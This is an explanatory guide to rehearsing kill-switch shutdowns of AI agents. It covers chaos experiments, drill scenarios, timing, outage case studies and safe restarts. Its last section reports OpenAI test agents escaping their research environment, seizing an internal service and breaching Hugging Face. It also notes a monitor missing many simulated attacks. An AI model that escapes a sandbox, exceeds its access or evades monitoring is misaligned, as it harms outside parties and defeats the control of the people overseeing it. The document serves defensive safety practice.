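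Netflix automated the idea with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down live servers at random. Netflix (2011) ran it during the working day with engineers standing by, so that nobody would notice the same failure at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Its engineers compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every week to check that the spare is inflated and you remember how to fit it.

All these exercises test whether a service keeps running when part of it fails, but a shutdown drill tests whether it stops. These aims can conflict, because a system that automatically replaces dead servers may also restart a runaway agent.

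### How a chaos experiment works

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* describes the method. Engineers choose a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour and predict that it will stay normal in both a control group and an experimental group. They then introduce a fault in the experimental group only and check whether the output differs between the two groups.

*A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) gives an example from Netflix in which a fictional engineer tests whether the site copes when a service called Gallery fails. She diverts 0.3% of traffic for 30 minutes and splits it between two new groups of servers running the usual software. In one group, every call to Gallery fails immediately, and the other group is the control. She predicts mostly successful requests in the control group and mostly successful fallbacks (substitute responses) in the group with the failures.

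The shop can use the same design with a different prediction. It predicts that when it stops four live copies of its agent and leaves four similar ones running, tool calls from the first group will fall to zero within a minute while calls from the second continue. Without the second group as a control, the team might credit the switch with a lull that would have happened anyway.

The choice of output matters too. If a healthy copy issues one refund an hour on average, at random times, there is an 85% chance that it will issue none in any given ten minutes. Ten minutes without a refund is therefore almost no evidence that the copy has stopped. A copy makes far more tool calls than refunds, so ten minutes without a tool call is much better evidence.

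Engineers also limit the damage an experiment can do. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) lists Netflix's rules. Experiments run only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, and concurrent experiments may together affect at most 5% of traffic in any one region. The software ends an experiment early if it detects too much harm to customers, and it doesn't run any while engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region. AWS's *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering* describes a commercial tool that can stop an experiment and roll it back when an alarm goes off.

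A shutdown drill needs an abort condition, such as more than 20 customers waiting for a human. Aborting the drill means turning the agent back on, so the team should make sure beforehand that it can do so.

### Four levels of drill

| Drill | What people do | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk-through | Read the procedure aloud and explain each step | Missing steps, contacts who have left, disagreement over who may decide | Whether any of the steps work |
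| Full stop in a test environment | Stop every copy in a replica of the system | Faults in the code, tools that finish late, confusing instructions | Expired live logins, wrong live settings |
| Partial live stop | Stop a few of the live copies | Faults in live accounts, settings and outside services | Faults in controls that all copies share |
| Unannounced live stop | Respond to a staged fault and stop everything | Slow detection, slow decisions, unreachable staff, faults that appear only when everything stops | Faults in situations that nobody staged |

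A talk-through takes little effort, but people can read a broken procedure and agree that it looks right. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, built a toy agent that checks an environment variable before every step and stops if the value is "on". An environment variable is a setting that a program receives when it starts. Changing it later from another window does not affect a program that is already running, so an operator who tried this would not stop the agent. Hemingway says that a production system would use a shared database or a flag service instead. Someone reading the code could easily miss the problem, as could an automated test that changed the variable inside the agent's own program, but an operator trying to stop the running agent would find it in seconds.

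AWS says that full drills outside production "catch everything tabletop exercises miss", but these drills can't find faults in live accounts and settings. A partial live stop can find them. But to stop four copies out of 40, the operator must use a rule that targets only those four, and that rule may work when the full switch doesn't. The operator also can't revoke the payment key for only four copies if all 40 share it. The shop could give the drill copies a separate key, but revoking that key wouldn't show whether the main key could be revoked.

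The most realistic drills take a lot of staff time and can disrupt service. Google's exercises take hundreds of staff several days, and they have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. At the shop, a talk-through takes five people an hour. If each conversation takes ten minutes, stopping all 40 copies for half an hour sends about 120 conversations to human staff or leaves those customers waiting.

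The shop should therefore start with the drills that disrupt customers least, so that it doesn't inconvenience 120 of them just to discover a wrong phone number. Google lets a service "prefail" a test it clearly can't survive, which avoids an outage that would teach nobody anything, but it doesn't let any service "prepass". Likewise, the shop can cancel a live drill if the stop failed in the test environment, but it should never skip one because the stop worked there.

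Staff can know some details of an unannounced drill in advance. Google announces the week or month three to four months ahead, and AWS advises telling staff the day and the environment but not the events, their timing or their order. A company that can't stop every live agent can still stage an unannounced alarm and have the operator stop a few test copies. It would learn how long people take to notice and decide, with very little disruption to customers.

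### A drill for the refund agent

This drill stops all 40 live copies, so the shop should run it only after less disruptive drills have succeeded. The same script works in a test environment.

In the scenario, the agent seems to be refunding customers for parcels they did receive. Before the drill, staff place thirty test orders for £1 each and receive the parcels. During the drill, they complain that nothing arrived, and the organisers feed the agent false delivery records for those orders. The agent is working normally when it issues the refunds, but the on-call engineer sees what looks like a fault. The refunds go back to the company's own cards.

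One complaint arrives every 40 seconds, so in ten minutes the agent pays about 15 of these refunds and about seven ordinary ones. This rate would usually be too low to trip a circuit breaker on the refund tool, which might otherwise stop the refunds before anyone used the kill switch. The organisers also set up the other unfinished work that a stop test needs, including a payment in the overnight queue.

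The organiser runs the scenario from a separate room. Whoever is on call acts as the operator and responds as they would in a real emergency. An observer sits with the operator, writes down times and questions, and gives no help. A fourth person watches the live system and can end the drill. AWS recommends ending it if a real incident happens.

The team writes down a prediction for each stage before the drill:

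- An alert within 240 seconds of the first false refund.
- A decision to stop within 360 seconds of the alert.
- 30 seconds to use the switch.
- 60 seconds until every copy has acted on it.

It also predicts that the stop will meet every condition on its pass checklist. AWS notes that an experiment without such criteria is just "an interesting demo". InfoQ suggests filing each experiment as a formal change request, because this forces the team to document normal behaviour and the conditions for rolling back.

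Staff know which week the drill is in. At 10:12 on Wednesday, the organiser releases the first complaint without telling the operator, because noticing the fault is part of the test. The clock starts when the first £1 refund appears in the payment company's records, not when the complaint is released, so that any delay in staging the fault doesn't count against the operator.

After the alert, the operator decides to stop the agent and follows the runbook: turn off `refund_agent_enabled`, hold the overnight queue, and revoke the payment key. If the operator forgets the queue, nobody reminds them, because finding forgotten steps is one of the drill's main purposes. If the operator still hasn't acted when the test complaints run out after 20 minutes, the organiser ends the scenario and records a failed stop.

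Operators at other companies may have more to do at this step. *Airlock* reports that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has no command that cancels every task at once, so the operator must list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. The framework CrewAI has no stop or cancel control, only limits on time and number of steps. A drill would show how long it takes an operator to stop the agents without such a control, and whether the team should write a script to do it.

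The team works through its checklist one minute after the agent is switched off, and again after the slowest tool's time limit, which is 15 minutes at the shop. The shop doesn't want to leave the agent off until 2 a.m. to check the overnight job, so the operator starts the job by hand while the agent is off. If the job ignores the flag, the payment company will refuse its requests because of the revoked key, and the refusals will appear in the records. This doesn't test the scheduler that normally starts the job, so someone should check separately that no second copy runs from another server.

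Before restarting, the team lists which actions finished and which didn't. It creates a new payment key, releases the queue and starts one copy. If that copy neither repeats a finished refund nor drops an unfinished one, the team starts the other 39. Joshi describes a harness fault that could spoil this step, in which the program stops correctly but then crashes on exit and skips its closing routines. If those routines save the list of completed actions, the restart begins with wrong information.

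The team reviews the drill the same day. Suppose the alert took 190 seconds, the decision 580, using the switch 135 and propagation 93, for a total of 998 seconds instead of the predicted 690. The observer noted that the operator spent four minutes looking for someone to approve the stop, then had to reset a password before changing the flag, which explains most of the difference. The team assigns each fault an owner and a deadline, and repeats the failed part of the drill after the repair.

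*Weathering the Unexpected* says such tests have almost no value unless people fix the problems they find, and that the focus should be on repairs instead of reprimands. An operator who expects blame for the slow decision has a reason not to report the four minutes spent looking for approval.

### Three harder versions

Once the basic drill goes well, the team can make it harder one change at a time, so it can tell which change caused a failure.

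The team could first run the drill without the usual operator. The engineer who wrote the runbook stays in the room but may not speak, while the person on the rota with the least practice carries out the shutdown. Every question that person asks points to a gap in the instructions.

The people available in an emergency can lack authority as well as knowledge. In one DiRT exercise, Google moved its system for tracking approvals to another location, but all the critical approvers were in the office that the exercise had cut off, and only they could change the list of approvers. In another, staff at a data centre had to buy large amounts of diesel without their usual approvers and didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure. They found an employee willing to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. If only one manager at the shop may approve a shutdown, the team should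 run the drill while that manager is on a flight.

In the next version, the organiser blocks the agent's connection to the flag service before the fault begins. The team has to predict what the agent's copies will do. They might keep using the last flag value they read, which was "on", or switch to a limited mode. In Hemingway's first experiment, a missing value lets the agent continue, although the post as a whole recommends controls that fail closed, meaning they stop the agent when something breaks.

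The operator then has to revoke the payment and email keys and kill the agent's processes, possibly without the usual tools. In Google's simulated earthquake, the loss of a data centre made authentication systems fail unexpectedly, which locked most teams out of their workstations. AWS recommends keeping runbooks somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent's infrastructure, with offline copies for on-call staff. The drill should include opening one of those copies.

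The last version **stops a long task halfway**. A customer files a claim for 30 missing parcels, and a helper agent spends 20 minutes collecting the delivery records. The operator uses the switch after ten minutes. The team checks that the helper stops too, and that the agent later resumes with an accurate record of the finished work. The team should then repeat the test, stopping the agent while the harness is waiting to retry a failed lookup. Joshi lists a fault in which the harness treats a stop at that moment as an ordinary failure, which could lead it to retry the lookup.

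### Where the time goes

The four predicted times matter more as the number of agents grows. If the shop runs 200 copies before Christmas and each takes one action every 10 seconds, together they take 20 actions a second.

| Stage | Time | Actions during that time |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 240 s | 4,800 |
| Deciding to stop | 360 s | 7,200 |
| Using the switch | 30 s | 600 |
| Propagation | 60 s | 1,200 |
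| **Total** | **690 s** | **13,800** |

The agents can take up to 13,800 actions before the last copy acts on the switch, and up to 200 more, one per copy, may still be in progress at that point. The real total would probably be a little lower. If the copies pick up the new setting at times spread evenly over the minute, they take about 600 actions during propagation instead of 1,200.

Halving the decision time prevents 3,600 actions, or 26% of the total, and may require only a rule agreed in advance about when to stop. Cutting propagation from 60 seconds to 5 prevents up to 1,100, or 8%, but engineers will be tempted to work on it because they can improve it with code. Faster propagation becomes more valuable if a circuit breaker stops the agents automatically, since no one has to decide first.

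A drill that begins with someone saying "turn off the agent now" measures only the last 90 seconds, which account for 13% of the actions. It can still find a broken switch, but it doesn't test the earlier stages, in which most of the harm would happen. A review of 1,213 AI incidents by Perez offers some evidence that the human side deserves this attention. It identified 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. Authority here means more than an engineer's permission to change a flag, so the figures support the general point more than any particular drill.

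The team should measure propagation time even when it knows the setting. InfoQ describes a payment system in which a switchover took 93 seconds despite a 60-second setting, because intermediate servers had stored the old address. In the example, the extra 33 seconds would allow up to 660 more actions.

Detection can take far longer than four minutes. Hemingway retells an account of a four-agent system in which two agents passed messages back and forth for eleven days. Every health check passed, and nobody noticed until someone opened a $47,000 bill.

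One successful detection may also be luck. Axios describes a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring, taken from the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Over ten trials, the monitoring missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other twelve only sometimes. A single trial of any of those twelve could have given either result. The shop should stage several different faults over the year before it relies on its 240-second estimate.

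### Research that injects faults into agents

Several researchers have applied fault injection to AI agents, mainly to find out whether the agents still finish their work. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Some runs reworded the instructions. Others made tools time out, refuse requests because of a rate limit, or return incomplete data.

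In 480 runs with Gemini, the success rate fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with the most heavily reworded ones. In separate runs with one type of fault each, agents succeeded 98.75% of the time with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits, but with only 80 runs of each type, that is a difference of four runs. Both models are also long out of date.

AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a 2026 tool by Gou Tan and colleagues that intercepts a model's replies before they reach the agent's software. It can simulate 65 faults, including server errors, timeouts, empty replies and replies cut off partway. The developers tested the faults on five agent systems with four models. In a system that passes work along a fixed sequence of agents, the faults lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on a set of programming problems by an average of 49 percentage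 points. The drop was 18 to 24 points in three other systems.

The fixed-sequence agent system was the least robust with all four models, but a system in which agents debate each other was second worst with Claude and the most robust with GPT-5.2. These results don't fully support the developers' conclusion that a system's design determines its robustness, which they base on the systems ranking in the same order whichever model they use.

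Quiet faults did more harm than obvious ones, which is more useful to know when planning a drill. Agents usually retried after a server error, but a reply cut off partway looked valid and spread through the system. Diagnostic methods correctly identified these cut-off replies only 4.3% of the time. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in five agent set-ups, which passed about nine in ten tests with failing tools but just under half of those with bad data.

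Messages between agents can also fail without an immediate signal. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages in more than 29,000 runs. Among runs with complete records, 20.7% of failures gave no immediate signal, rising to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. The experiments did not include stop orders. But if the shop's main agent has to tell its helpers to stop, that order is also a message, so the drill should check each helper directly.

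None of this research tests whether an agent can be stopped. The 65 faults in AgentChaos don't include a stop order, and its "timeout" is a simulated delay in the model's reply, so it can't show whether a tool keeps running after the harness times out. Gupta, AgentChaos, and Zhou and colleagues all count a completed task as a success, so an agent that ignored a stop order and finished its work would pass.

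Some of the tools could still help with a drill. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents one that can delay a chosen tool call and label the delay in the run's log. In a test environment, the shop could use it to hold a refund call open for 15 seconds while the operator turns off the flag. Waiting for a slow call by chance would take much longer.

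In one experiment, delaying a single message by a second in ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, lengthened runs by an average of 59 seconds but a median of only 6.6. A few very slow runs must have pulled up the average, and some of the increase may be ordinary variation, since agents rarely do a task the same way twice.

The experiments by Khan and Munirathinam test stopping, but without human operators. They cover what happens after someone orders a stop, which is the shortest part of the emergency in the timing example.

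### Published accounts of real drills

No company seems to have published an account of a drill in which its staff shut down live AI agents. Hemingway's experiments use a toy agent that only simulates spending money. AWS publishes instructions for drills but no results from them. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells "Agent Kill Switch", which cuts off the resources an agent needs, but that doesn't show that any customer has rehearsed using it. Meta regularly tests the switches that turn off app features, which is probably the closest published practice, but those switches don't control agents.

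Companies may well run such drills in private. They have little reason to publish how their switch failed, and some details could help an attacker. But without published results, nobody outside these companies can say how long a typical shutdown takes or how often one fails. The 240 seconds for detection and 360 for the decision are assumptions, and a team can replace them only by timing its own staff.

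## Preventing harm from the switch, the drill and the restart

Timing a live drill means using the kill switch on a system that customers depend on. This can do harm even if the agent stops as planned, because the switch may break something else, the drill may leave false data behind, and the restarted agent may pay the same refund twice.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors and check each request for attacks before passing it on. In early December 2025 the company was hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, software that many websites use. It was gradually rolling out a change that raised the amount of each request its servers hold in memory for inspection from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal tool for testing security rules couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned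 the tool off with a kill switch.

According to Cloudflare (2025), staff had used this switch to limit several earlier incidents, and this time they followed the written procedure. The change began to spread at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Many websites then returned only error pages. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all sites were working again a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web (HTTP) traffic.

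Each of Cloudflare's security rules has an action, such as blocking a request or logging it. A rule with the action "execute" runs another set of rules. The testing tool relied on a rule of this type, and nobody had ever used the kill switch on one. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

```
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = all_results[rule.execute.position]
```

After an "execute" rule runs normally, it has a record, also called `execute`, which holds the position of its results in a list. The code looks up that position and copies the results into the record. The kill switch correctly stopped the rule from running, so the record didn't exist. But the rule's action was still "execute", so the second line tried to read a position from the missing record. The program failed, and the visitor got an error page.

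Checking first that the record existed would have prevented the outage. The mistake had been hidden for many years in the code of a switch that had worked every time staff used it. Only the older of two versions of the program that handles requests contained the mistake, so sites on the newer version stayed up.

Cloudflare releases new software in stages and watches for errors at each one. The kill switch bypassed those stages because it used a separate configuration system, which sends every change to all servers within seconds. If the change had gone to 1% of servers first, and traffic was even across them, errors would have hit about 0.28% of traffic. Alerts in the actual incident took three minutes, so a five-minute pause at that stage might have been enough to catch the fault. But an alert based on the network-wide average could miss such a small rise, so engineers would have needed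 to compare the changed servers with the others, as in a chaos experiment.

The engineers probably didn't need an instant change either, because the testing tool had no effect on customer traffic. Google recommends choosing a response whose risk fits the severity of the incident. It learned this from a YouTube outage in which a risky attempt to shed load set off a cascading failure.

### Testing each switch on each capability

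Cloudflare's earlier successes were evidence only about the types of rule on which staff had tried the switch. A list of switches with the date of each one's last test would have hidden this gap. A table of switches against the agent's capabilities makes it visible. The online shop's table might look like this:

| Switch turned off | Refund to one card | Refund split across two cards | Email to customer | Helper's record search |
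|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refund_agent_enabled` | Stops: tested | Stops: untested | Stops: tested | Stops: tested |
| `refund_tool_enabled` | Stops: tested | Stops: untested | Continues: tested | Continues: untested |
| `email_tool_enabled` | Continues: untested | Continues: untested | Stops: tested | Continues: untested |
| `helper_agents_enabled` | Continues: tested | Continues: untested | Continues: untested | Stops: tested |

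All four switches have passed a test of the job they are named after, but half of the 16 cells are untested.

The "continues" cells matter because a switch can stop its target and still break something else, as Cloudflare's did. A test that checked only whether the rule had stopped would have passed while websites were going down. The same could happen at the shop if its harness records each refund with the reference number of the confirmation email. When an operator turned off `email_tool_enabled`, there would be no reference number, and the harness would crash in every conversation that includes a refund.

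The table should have a separate column for each kind of action that the code handles differently. A split refund, for example, needs its own column even though a customer would see it as just another refund. The team can find such cases by searching the program for places where it branches on the type of action. If two versions of the harness are running, each needs its own table. A test on Cloudflare's newer software would have passed without showing whether the older version worked.

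A small team can't test every combination at once, so it should start with the ones an operator is most likely to use in an emergency, especially those that involve money. If the agent is paying out thousands of pounds in split refunds, an operator should use the switch even if nobody has tested it on them. But the runbook should warn that the switch is untested in this case, so that the operator is ready to revoke the payment key if it fails.

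### Fast stops and gradual rollouts

Rolling out every use of the switch gradually would have helped Cloudflare, but it would make a real emergency worse. When the shop's agent malfunctions, its 40 copies together pay 20 wrong refunds a minute. If the operator stops four copies and then watches for five minutes, the other 36 pay 90 more refunds, which cost £4,050 at £45 each.

Google had a problem with a slow switch in June 2025. It had released new code, region by region, for the service that checks permissions and usage limits for Google Cloud. The faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the release. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report that on 12 June a policy change with blank fields spread worldwide "within seconds". It crashed the service in every region.

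The new code had a kill switch, which Google calls a "red button". According to the timeline quoted in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025), engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the red button ready by about minute 25, and finished rolling it out by minute 40. So the outage continued for half an hour after they knew what to turn off. Congdon concludes that kill switches are necessary but can't replace trying out new code gradually.

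The best way to ease the conflict is to rehearse gradually so that the emergency stop can be instant. In a drill the agent is healthy, so a five-minute pause causes no wrong refunds. The operator can stop one copy, then four, then all forty, checking at each stage that everything else still works. Once the switch has passed at full scale with the agent's current capability, the operator can use it on every copy at once in an emergency. The final stage has to use the exact command from the emergency runbook, not the one that selects only a few copies. Google's case shows that the rehearsal must also run the code in question, because a staged release that never reaches the faulty line is no safer than an instant one.

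The shop can also reserve the instant route for emergencies. When it turns off an unwanted feature and there is no urgency, it can do so in the same stages as a software release. It can always turn the agent back on gradually, since a slow restart makes customers wait but doesn't cause wrong refunds.

Gergely Orosz points out in *The Pulse* that gradual configuration rollouts take a lot of work to build and slow down every deployment. He argues that they make little sense for smaller companies, where fast development usually matters more. That is a fair objection to a system as elaborate as Cloudflare's. But the shop has only ten workers, so it would get much of the benefit from a runbook rule to change one worker and wait five minutes before changing the rest.

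### Cloudflare's remedies

The December outage was Cloudflare's second in under three weeks. In the first, on 18 November, an automatically generated file grew too large for the software that read it, and copies of it spread across the network. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) listed more global kill switches among the remedies. A kill switch then set off the outage on 5 December. Cloudflare was already working on slower, safer configuration changes that it believed would have helped, but it hadn't finished deploying them.

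Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the second outage, called instant configuration changes "rarely necessary". Cloudflare promised to release configuration in stages and to review how each system behaves when something it depends on fails. It also promised to improve emergency access for staff, because its own security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed during both outages. The deadline was the end of March 2026.

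On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if health checks fail. Teams can use it for control flags like the one in the December outage. Staff now have backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using these backups in a drill on 7 April. Cloudflare also wrote down its engineering rules, and AI reviewers check new code against them. It believes these rules would have blocked the faulty code behind both outages.

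Cloudflare's announcement only partly resolves the conflict over speed. The company says that "in most cases" its configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, but it doesn't explain how fast an emergency kill switch now spreads or who may skip the stages.

When Cloudflare's software can't read a new configuration, it now keeps using the last one that worked. Agent operators should be careful about copying this remedy. It suits a company whose main job is to keep traffic flowing, but it would let a cut-off copy of the shop's agent keep paying refunds.

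Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the remedies have worked, and a few months without an incident would be weak evidence that they have. Clusters and gaps are normal even when nothing has changed. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2025) shows that if 12 accidents fall at random over a year, the probability of exactly one in each month is about 1 in 18,600.

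### Reliability work that causes outages

The resilience programme itself caused an outage. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Under the programme, engineers automated the risky manual job of removing blocks that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the automated task requested the list of blocks awaiting deletion but left the value of that setting empty. The server treated this as a request for all blocks, and the task began deleting them. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later.

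This was another untested cell, because engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow but not the task changing customers' data on its own. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, adds that cleanup is always dangerous, because nobody can be completely sure something is unused, but that leaving things in place is risky too. A team deciding whether to remove stale flags faces the same two risks.

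*A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (Hochstein, 2017) proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual attempt to deal with a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a part meant to improve reliability. Its examples are three large AWS outages. In one, engineers were investigating a slow billing system. In another, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service. The third involved a memory leak in a program that monitored the health of other servers.

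Three examples are weak evidence for a claim about most major incidents, especially because Hochstein noticed the pattern first and then picked cases that fit it. A company as large as Amazon has so many reliability features that one of them would probably be involved in most outages anyway. A fair test would also count the incidents that such features cut short, but companies rarely publish those.

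Hochstein also makes the more modest claim that every reliability feature adds complexity and can therefore fail in ways nobody foresaw. That is hard to dispute, and it is a good reason to keep stop code short and to avoid adding a fifth switch that overlaps with the other four. But it doesn't justify running an agent with no switch, and Hochstein is "a huge fan" of kill switches.

### Test data left behind at Knight Capital

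A drill can cause harm after it ends. In October 2011, Knight Capital ran a weekend disaster recovery test using test data, ten months before the error that cost it over $460 million. When trading began on Monday morning, one of its desks was still using the test data to generate automatic price quotes. The SEC puts the loss at nearly $7.5 million.

Knight limited the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade went through, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. The second change was the most useful because it limits the loss from bad quotes whatever caused them, but Knight applied it only to that system. The SEC criticised Knight for not considering whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders, and for having no way to detect that a system was relying on out-of-date data.

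The shop's drill creates a similar risk. To feed the agent false delivery records, the organisers might point its courier lookup at a stand-in server that holds a copy of the courier's data. If they forget to switch it back, the agent will read old records the next day. Parcels that have arrived since then will still look missing, and the agent will refund them. A checklist reminder helps, but it is safer to make the stand-in server return an error for any order outside the thirty test orders. Real customers' orders would then cause a visible fault within minutes.

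The procedure for undoing a drill can also fail. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that caused an outage, which lasted longer because the rollback procedures were flawed and nobody had tested them. Google now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before large tests of that kind.

### Restarting with half-finished work

At Cloudflare in February 2026, stopping the runaway task took 50 minutes, but restoring service took another four hours and 17 minutes. Most affected customers had lost only the announcement of their addresses and could restore it themselves from a settings page. Others had also lost some or all of the links between their addresses and Cloudflare's products. Those who had lost all these links waited longest, because engineers had to resend the missing settings to every machine.

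Stopping an agent can leave its work in similar disorder. Some refunds are complete, some never began, and for others the harness sent the request but never received a reply. If the harness retries an unanswered refund, it may pay the customer twice, but if it assumes the refund went through, the customer may get nothing.

Xu measured this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (November 2026). An idempotent action has the same effect whether the harness requests it once or several times. A common way to achieve this is to number each action and have the receiving system ignore numbers it has already processed. Xu interrupted tool calls in ten ways, including crashes, lost replies and hard stops. The calls added an alert, created or updated a support ticket, or moved a case from one state to the next. A separate log at the receiving end recorded what actually happened.

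The full set-up numbered each action and recorded it before sending it. After a crash, it checked with the receiving system whether the action had taken effect, a step Xu calls reconciliation.

| Set-up | Repeated actions | Outcome unclear after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Three simpler harnesses (each) | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full set-up without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full set-up | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

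Numbering the actions was enough to prevent duplicates, but it didn't show whether an interrupted action had gone through. At the shop, no customer would be refunded twice, but someone would have to look up every interrupted refund by hand. The simpler harnesses left fewer outcomes uncertain, probably because they repeated most actions instead of checking them.

In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, the simpler harnesses repeated every alert and every ticket change, but never repeated a change to a case's state. The receiving system prevented this by checking the case's current state first and refusing a second, identical change. The shop could add a similar guard by having its order system approve a refund only if that order has no earlier refund.

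This guard covers duplicate refunds that numbering misses. While the agent is off, staff may refund a waiting customer themselves, and that refund has a different number from the agent's. A customer who gives up waiting may also open a second conversation about the same parcel. In both cases the payment company would treat the two refunds as unrelated, but the order system would show that they are for the same order.

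These protections slow the harness down. Xu's full set-up handled about one-seventh as many actions as the simplest one, with 42 a second instead of 319 on one machine and about 3 instead of 21 on a slower one. The shop's 200 Christmas copies take 20 actions a second, so the slower machine could not keep up with the full set-up. The full set-up also does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu made evidence fail to save, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

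Xu built both the harness and the receiving system, ran each trial on a single machine and used the same 24 cases throughout, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. But each protection worked for a clear reason, so the pattern should hold for any receiving system that recognises repeated numbers and can report what it has done.

The shop can't leave this to its agent framework. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) and *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describe frameworks that run tool calls again on resuming. A harness can also erase the record of an action. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of how well agents do AI research, removes unfinished tool calls from the end of an interrupted agent's history to avoid confusing the model. This is sensible for research experiments, but it would leave the shop's agent with no record of having requested a refund, and the agent might request it again under a new number.

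### Clearing the backlog

Work builds up while an agent is off and can arrive all at once when the agent restarts. After Cloudflare fixed the main fault in November 2025, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard. Automatic retries added to the load, and the dashboard had problems for another 50 minutes until engineers gave it more capacity.

Google's red button had a similar after-effect. According to the copy of Google's report published by its customer Ventrata, the restarting tasks created a "herd effect" in some larger regions and overloaded the database they all depended on. Cybersecurity News reports that most regions recovered within two hours, but that one large region took longer.

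If the shop's agent is off for half an hour and human staff don't take over, about 120 conversations will be waiting. Forty copies that were already fully busy will never catch up. Ten extra copies can handle 60 conversations an hour, so they would clear the backlog in two hours. Starting all fifty copies at once could overload the courier's slow website, but starting one every 15 seconds spreads the load over about 12 minutes.

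Someone should review the overnight queue before releasing it, because it may hold the mistaken refunds that led the operator to stop the agent.

### Safeguards in order

For a live drill, the shop can apply these safeguards in this order. In a real emergency, the operator stops every copy at once, then continues from step 5.

1. Choose an untested cell from the table and try it in the test environment. Check what stops and what should continue.
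2. Turn the agent back on in the test environment, using the written restart procedure.
3. List every false record, test order, temporary key and changed setting in the drill. Give each one an owner and, where possible, an automatic expiry time.
4. Use the switch on one live copy, then four, then all forty. At each stage, wait longer than the alerts normally take and compare the stopped copies with those still running.
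5. Once the agent has stopped, hold the queue. Ask the payment company about every refund that has no recorded reply, and mark each one as paid, unpaid or unknown. A person decides what to do about the unknown ones.
6. Remove everything on the list from step 3, and have a second person check that it has gone.
7. Start one copy, then add the others gradually. For the first hour, set the circuit breaker on the refund tool to trip at ten refunds in ten minutes for each group of four copies, instead of using one limit for the whole agent. Cloudflare planned a similar breaker after its February outage, to halt changes that happen too fast or too broadly.
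8. On the next working morning, compare the agent's first ten refunds with the courier's own website. Knight's leftover test data did no damage until the market opened on Monday.

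## Practising the decision to stop an agent

Even a kill switch that has passed every test does nothing until someone decides to use it. In the shop's timing example, that decision took more than half of the total time. OpenAI has published dates and times showing how its staff handled several such decisions in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's decisions around the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their research environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability.

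The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know the significance of this |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research environment, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
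| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing yet (the agents were breaking into Hugging Face) | The evaluations continued |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The security tool detected unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
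| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the breach at Hugging Face | OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym launches |

OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so staff may have thought the scanning was a normal part of the test. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the security specialist Jake Williams, who calls OpenAI's failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". His criticism fits early July better than 27 June, because by July responders had proof that the agents had taken over a service.

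OpenAI interrupted the evaluations in early July, fixed the faults it knew about and restarted, and the breach began four days later. A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the breach either, if OpenAI had restarted as quickly.

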